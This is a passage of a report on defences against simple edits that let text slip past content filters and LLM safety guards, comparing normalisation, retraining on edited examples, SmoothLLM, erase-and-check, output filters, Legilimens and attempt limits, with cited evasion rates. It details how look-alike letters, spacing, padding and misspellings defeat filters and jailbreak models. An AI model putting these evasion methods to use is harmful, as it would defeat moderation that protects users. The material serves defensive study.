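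Better refusals have not fully solved the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can sometimes still get a harmful answer by rewording the request or splitting it into smaller ones. The report concludes that preventing some harms may require several layers of safeguards, because each safeguard has limits.

A model that resists elaborate attacks probably resists most simple edits too, but only a direct test could show how often the edits work. IBM's results can't replace that test, because results for one small model don't reliably predict results even for another. With the emotional phrase and both instructions in the prompt, success rates ranged from almost zero for Llama 3 to as much as 91 percent for Vicuna.

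## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences clean up a text before the filter checks it, and others teach the filter to recognise edited text. A service can also run the filter on several versions of a text, or check something other than the user's wording. All of these add false positives, computation or both. Few published tests measure false positives on harmless text that merely looks edited, so it is often unclear how many a defence adds.

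### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation rewrites a text into a standard form before the filter checks it. This message contains a wide "Y" of the kind used in East Asian typesetting, a digit, a line feed, an extra space and a typo:

> Ｙuo are an
> 1di ot

The table follows it through four steps, with a slash for the line feed.

| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode forms | Replaces wide, circled and other variants of a letter with the plain letter | Yuo are an / 1di ot |
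| Look-alike letters | Replaces digits and foreign letters with the letters they resemble | Yuo are an / idi ot |
| Spaces and line feeds | Turns line feeds into spaces, removes extra spaces and joins fragments that form a known word | Yuo are an idiot |
| Spelling | Replaces each unknown word with the closest known one | You are an idiot |

The toy filter gives the original message a score of −1 and the cleaned-up version a score of 3. The cleanup has to replace the digit before joining the fragments, because joining them first would produce "1diot", which is not a known word.

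Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines the conversions in the first step. The other steps involve guessing, and a wrong guess can turn harmless text into an insult:

- Replacing digits turns "Flight 455" into "Flight ass". Software can avoid this by converting only digits that share a word with letters.
- Removing accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus).
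- Joining fragments turns "Who does PR at your firm?" into "Who does prat your firm?", and "prat" is a mild British insult.
- Correcting spelling can turn the surname "Moran" into "moron" if the dictionary doesn't contain the name.

Correction can also hide an insult. "Idot" is one letter away from both "idiot" and "dot", and the software may choose "dot".

To avoid losing insults this way, a service can check both the original and the cleaned-up text and block the message if either scores above the threshold. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones. Checking only the originals catches 800 of them and blocks 1 percent of the harmless messages. Checking both versions catches 900 but blocks 1.5 percent. The second check then wrongly blocks about 5,000 more harmless messages to catch 100 more harmful ones, or 50 for each extra catch. That ratio may be higher for a filter that already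 blocks too many harmless messages because of certain words, as AutoMod did in the Twitch audit.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested a standard spell-checker as a defence against swapped letters. It helped all seven of their hate speech classifiers, but some more than others. On tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, swapped letters had cut the CNN+GRU classifier's F1 from 0.76 to 0.27, and the spell-checker brought it back to 0.68. On tweets about refugees and Muslims, the same kind of classifier recovered only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 on unedited text. The researchers had designed the swaps to be hard to correct, so ordinary typos might be easier to fix. They didn't report false positives separately.

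They also tried removing every space from both the training texts and the texts to be checked. "You are an idiot", "You are an idi ot" and "Youareanidiot" then become the same string, so adding or removing spaces can't affect the score. The two character-based classifiers scored 0.74 and 0.72 this way, slightly below the 0.75 on unedited text with spaces. The method doesn't work for word-based classifiers, which need the spaces, or for blocklists, which would find "twit" in "at wits' end".

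### Training on edited examples

A developer can also edit harmful messages with a program, label the results harmful, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. Wang and colleagues did this with their BERT classifier for abusive tweets. They added only 300 messages, equal to about 2 percent of the original training data, but evasion rates fell for every kind of edit.

| Edit | Evasion rate before retraining | Evasion rate after retraining |
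|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Letters built from two characters | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| Characters added | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Letters masked | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Letters swapped | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Homophones | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Abbreviations | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Words in another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Harmless text around the message | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Several edits together | 81.4% | 3.5% |

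Accuracy on the original test tweets fell only from 91.5 to 91.2 percent, or about 15 tweets in nearly 5,000. But this figure is a poor measure of false positives, because only about 17 percent of the tweets in the dataset are neither hateful nor offensive. If the classifier counts both hateful and offensive tweets as abuse, the test contained about 830 harmless tweets. Fifteen more mistakes on those tweets would raise the false positive rate by 1.8 percentage points.

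The labels may be a bigger problem. All 300 added messages were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat altered spelling itself as a sign of abuse. If so, it would be more likely to flag Deutsche Welle's asterisks, for example. The accuracy test would hardly reveal this, because it probably contained few harmless messages with disguised words.

Gröndahl and colleagues reduced this risk by adding edited versions of both hateful and harmless texts to the training data, which doubled its size. The table shows F1 scores for the hateful class on edited text after retraining on the same kind of edit, with the change since before retraining in brackets.

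| Classifier | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | All spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.71 (+0.11) | 0.74 (+0.13) | 0.71 (−0.04) | 0.75 (+0.21) | 0.68 (+0.20) |
| Simple neural network, characters | 0.71 (+0.16) | 0.73 (+0.14) | 0.71 (−0.04) | 0.76 (+0.20) | 0.72 (+0.22) |
| CNN+GRU, hateful or not | 0.35 (+0.04) | 0.33 (+0.33) | 0.34 (+0.30) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.38 (+0.34) |
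| CNN+GRU, racist or sexist or neither | 0.67 (+0.40) | 0.77 (+0.68) | 0.66 (+0.23) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.75 (+0.11) |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.61 (+0.38) | 0.76 (+0.73) | 0.63 (+0.55) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.70 (+0.52) |
| LSTM, words | 0.66 (+0.26) | 0.71 (+0.52) | 0.64 (+0.22) | 0.02 (+0.02) | 0.68 (+0.41) |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.42 (+0.12) | 0.48 (+0.44) | 0.44 (+0.26) | 0.02 (+0.01) | 0.44 (−0.04) |

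Retraining worked well against digit substitutions because the program always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so an altered insult looked the same in training and in the test. Added spaces are less predictable because a space can split a five-letter word in four places. A message of ten such words has more than a million versions with one space in each word.

Retraining on messages with all the spaces removed barely helped the word-based classifiers. Each message became one long word that would probably never occur again, so the classifiers learned nothing they could use on other messages. The character-based classifiers recovered completely because messages without spaces still share short sequences of letters.

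Retraining also lowered some scores. Added spaces had not affected the character-based classifiers before, but after retraining their scores on such text fell from 0.75 to 0.71. The word-based logistic regression also handled added words worse, especially words common in non-hateful training texts, where its score fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The researchers attribute this to the mix of classes in its training data.

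Success on the edits used in training doesn't show that a classifier can handle new ones. If the toy filter learns weights for "1diot" and "idiiot", it still has none for "idoit". A neural classifier may generalise better, because different misspellings share some pieces. But both studies tested only the kinds of edit they had used in retraining, so neither shows how well the classifiers generalise to new kinds. A stronger test would leave one kind of edit out of the training data, then measure the evasion rate for that edit. Testing each of the eleven methods in MTTM this way would take eleven rounds of retraining.

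Automatic editing also produces some wrong labels, because an edit can remove a text's harmful meaning without changing its label. This may be tolerable, since LeanGuard still performed well after Na deliberately corrupted a large share of its training labels. Those errors were random, though, whereas a faulty editing program might repeat the same mistake and teach the classifier a false pattern.

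Only someone with access to a classifier's parameters can retrain it this way. A website that uses a commercial moderation service can normalise comments before sending them, but it has to rely on the provider for retraining.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards without any human labels, using paraphrases that a language model had written and checked. Each guard scored all the paraphrases of a reply, and the researchers calculated a single target score from those scores. They then trained the guard to move all its scores closer to the target.

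Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards calling everything safe and lowered their accuracy, so Pinneri and Louizos used a more cautious rule. If most paraphrases score low and a few score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it close to the low-scoring majority. If a few paraphrases score unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th.

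The table shows the results before and after training. "Changed verdicts" is the share of replies whose verdict changed under at least one paraphrase, averaged with equal weight over clearly unsafe, uncertain and clearly safe replies. The last column covers clearly safe replies rewritten in unusual styles that were not in the training data.

| Guard | Changed verdicts | Accuracy on a public benchmark | Changed verdicts, clearly safe replies in new styles |
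|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
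| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

All six guards became more consistent on ordinary paraphrases, and five became slightly more accurate. In the new styles, their verdicts on clearly unsafe replies also became more stable. But three guards became less stable on clearly safe replies, which means more false positives for people who write in unusual styles.

A guard model that rates paraphrases consistently may still be wrong. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so it classified both as unsafe, though neither looks obviously harmful without the rest of the conversation.

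Some of the paraphrases may also have had different meanings. Of the sentence pairs that the language model accepted from a standard set, people had rated only 64 percent as very similar. Stricter settings raised this to 92 percent but rejected most of the good paraphrases. Training a guard on pairs whose meanings differ teaches it to ignore differences that may matter.

Pinneri and Louizos worked with natural rewording of replies and say that their method doesn't address deliberate attacks. It could use misspelled or padded copies instead of paraphrases, but they didn't test this.

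### Checking altered copies

SmoothLLM is an early defence against strings that a program has tuned to make a language model answer harmful requests. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SMOOTHLLM* that changing about a tenth of the characters in these strings usually stops them from working. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge decides whether each reply is harmful, and the user receives one of the replies that agree with the majority verdict.

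Suppose each altered copy has a probability *α* of getting a harmless reply. With an odd number *N* of independent copies, the probability that most replies are harmless is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If one randomly changed copy of a prompt has an 80 percent chance of getting a harmless reply, a majority vote over eleven copies raises that chance to 99 percent. But if the chance for one copy is 30 percent, the vote lowers it to 8 percent. Voting therefore helps only when random changes break the attack more than half the time.

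Defences like SmoothLLM, which run a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, usually break attacks that rely on a tuned string of characters. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one such attack from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent on both. These defences have less effect on attacks written in ordinary language. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one of these on Vicuna and GPT-4.

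Simple edits are probably even harder to break this way. Changing a few characters in "Lovely photos! You are an idiot" leaves both the friendly opening and the insult readable. Random changes will also rarely turn "idoit" back into "idiot". The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't help, because it assumes that changing a certain number of characters always breaks the attack.

Each copy requires another reply from the target model. With just two copies, the attack on Vicuna still succeeded 14 to 40 percent of the time, depending on how the characters were changed. Damaging every prompt also worsens replies to ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on everyday common-sense questions fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. Robey and colleagues largely avoided this loss on another benchmark by answering the original prompt whenever the vote found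 nothing harmful.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), is better suited to simple edits. It deletes parts of a text, runs a filter on the original and each shortened copy, and blocks the text if the filter flags any version. If someone writes "You are an idiot. See you at practice on Tuesday", deleting the last six words leaves only the insult.

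Checking copies of a message with different parts deleted gives a firm but narrow guarantee. If the writer only added text, and the software tries every deletion that could undo the addition, one of the copies is the original message. So if the filter catches the original, it also catches the version with added text. The guarantee doesn't cover messages that the filter would have missed anyway. It also doesn't cover misspelled or removed words, because deleting more text can't restore a letter or a word.

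The number of checks depends on where the writer might have added text. These figures include the check of the full text.

| Possible addition | Checks for a text of 100 tokens | Checks for a text of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 3,811 |
| Up to three separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 | 1,333,501 |

Robey and colleagues consider this kind of checking impractical for most jailbreaks because the computation required grows with the length of the prompt. It is more realistic for short posts with a phrase added at the end, especially with a small filter. Na estimates that LeanGuard could run about a hundred checks with the computation a reasoning guard uses for one verdict. Harm-weighted pooling also protects against padding and needs only one pass, but it has no comparable guarantee.

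Deleting text can also create insults. Removing "not" from "You are not an idiot" leaves an insult, as does removing the last six words from "'You are an idiot' is what my boss told me". Even if the filter wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless copies, 21 independent checks would flag 19 percent of harmless texts. Real copies overlap heavily, so the actual figure should be lower, but extra checks can never reduce the number of false positives.

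### Checking something other than the prompt

A language model service can avoid many misspellings by filtering the reply instead of the prompt. This also protects against padding, because the friendly phrase is in the prompt, not the reply. Filtering the reply takes more compute than filtering the prompt, because the target model has to write the reply first, and users have to wait if the service checks the whole reply before showing any of it. It doesn't help with social media posts, which have no model reply to check.

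An output filter still depends on the prompt's wording if it checks the prompt together with the reply. Wu and colleagues tested several filters on replies, first with the original prompts and then with the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Accuracy fell from 89.5 to 73.8 percent for BeaverDam-7B, a model trained to judge replies, from 83 to 75 percent for GPT-4, and from 77.4 to 75.7 percent for Llama Guard 2. Checking the reply alone avoids this problem, but the filter then can't interpret a reply such as "Yes, that would work".

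Wu and colleagues' own filter, Legilimens, works on the target model's internal numbers instead of the text. To check a prompt, it uses the numbers that produce the first token of the reply, which depend on the whole prompt. To check a reply, it uses the numbers that produce the last token. A small network trained on these numbers then classifies the text as harmful or harmless.

Legilimens adds only 0.003 milliseconds per text, compared with 30 for BeaverDam-7B, because the target model has already done most of the computation. But it can't block a prompt before the target model processes it, as a separate filter can. Only a service with access to the model's internals can use it.

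A filter that uses the target model's own processing should detect more of what that model understands. Wu and colleagues ran three attack programs against Legilimens on 200 prompts, including one program that swaps letters for look-alikes, and none succeeded. In a test of heavier changes to a prompt's form, such as simple encodings, Legilimens missed 5 to 29 percent of harmful texts, depending on the target model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood these prompts. If so, many of the misses would be harmless, but the test measured only detection, not whether the models could answer.

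Legilimens also misses some unedited harmful requests. When Wu and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on a different set of 320 harmful requests, it caught between 59 and 91 percent, depending on the target model.

Services can also limit how often someone can try, which is most effective against automated search. The program that generated the tuned strings in the SmoothLLM tests uses about 256,000 queries per string by default, far more than an ordinary account needs. But a limit can't stop a search on someone's own copy of an open model, or a simple edit that works on the first attempt.

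The closest evidence on how persistence affects success comes from image generation. *Moderator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that changes an image model's parameters so that it draws a banned subject badly. The researchers trained a copy of the model to draw the subject more readily, then changed the original's parameters in the opposite direction. The model still accepts every prompt, so disguising a banned word does not help.

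Thirty-two people tried to produce banned images, with up to 15 attempts per task. With the altered model, 65 percent failed. The rest needed on average 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original model. Some succeeded by describing something similar, such as a "cute small tiger" when cats were banned. The banned subjects were harmless stand-ins, and success earned participants only one extra dollar, so determined attackers might have done better.

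The researchers set the 15-attempt cap for the study and didn't compare different limits. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 35 percent success rate over 15 attempts would correspond to roughly 2.8 percent per attempt. At that rate, a limit of five attempts would let 13 percent of people succeed, and a limit of 60 would let 82 percent. In practice, people differ in skill and learn from their failures.

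Altering the image model, a defence that does not depend on the prompt's wording, took 16 to 30 minutes, depending on the model's size. The quality of unrelated images fell as the researchers banned more subjects.

### Which defence suits which edit?

Output filters, Legilimens and limits on attempts can help against any of the seven simple edits when the target is a language model. The table covers defences that work on the text itself, which can also be used on social media posts.

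| Edit | Defences with test results | Untested defences that should help | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase before | Training on padded examples | Erase-and-check for text at the start; harm-weighted pooling | Text that pushes the message past the filter's input limit |
| Phrase after | Training on padded examples; harm-weighted pooling | Erase-and-check for text at the end | Quotations, which become insults when the ending is deleted |
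| Line feed | None | Turning line feeds into spaces; checking the whole message as well as each line | No published evasion rate for line feeds alone |
| Added or missing space | Training on split words; removing all spaces for character-based classifiers | Joining fragments that form a known word | Word-based classifiers when all spaces are missing |
| Misspelling or look-alike letter | Spell-checking; training on altered words | A table of look-alike letters | New spellings, and names that resemble insults |
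| Repeated word | None | Reducing repeated words to one; erase-and-check | No test of repetition without other changes |
| Removed word | None | Training on harmful messages without obvious trigger words | Normalisation and erase-and-check can't restore a missing word |
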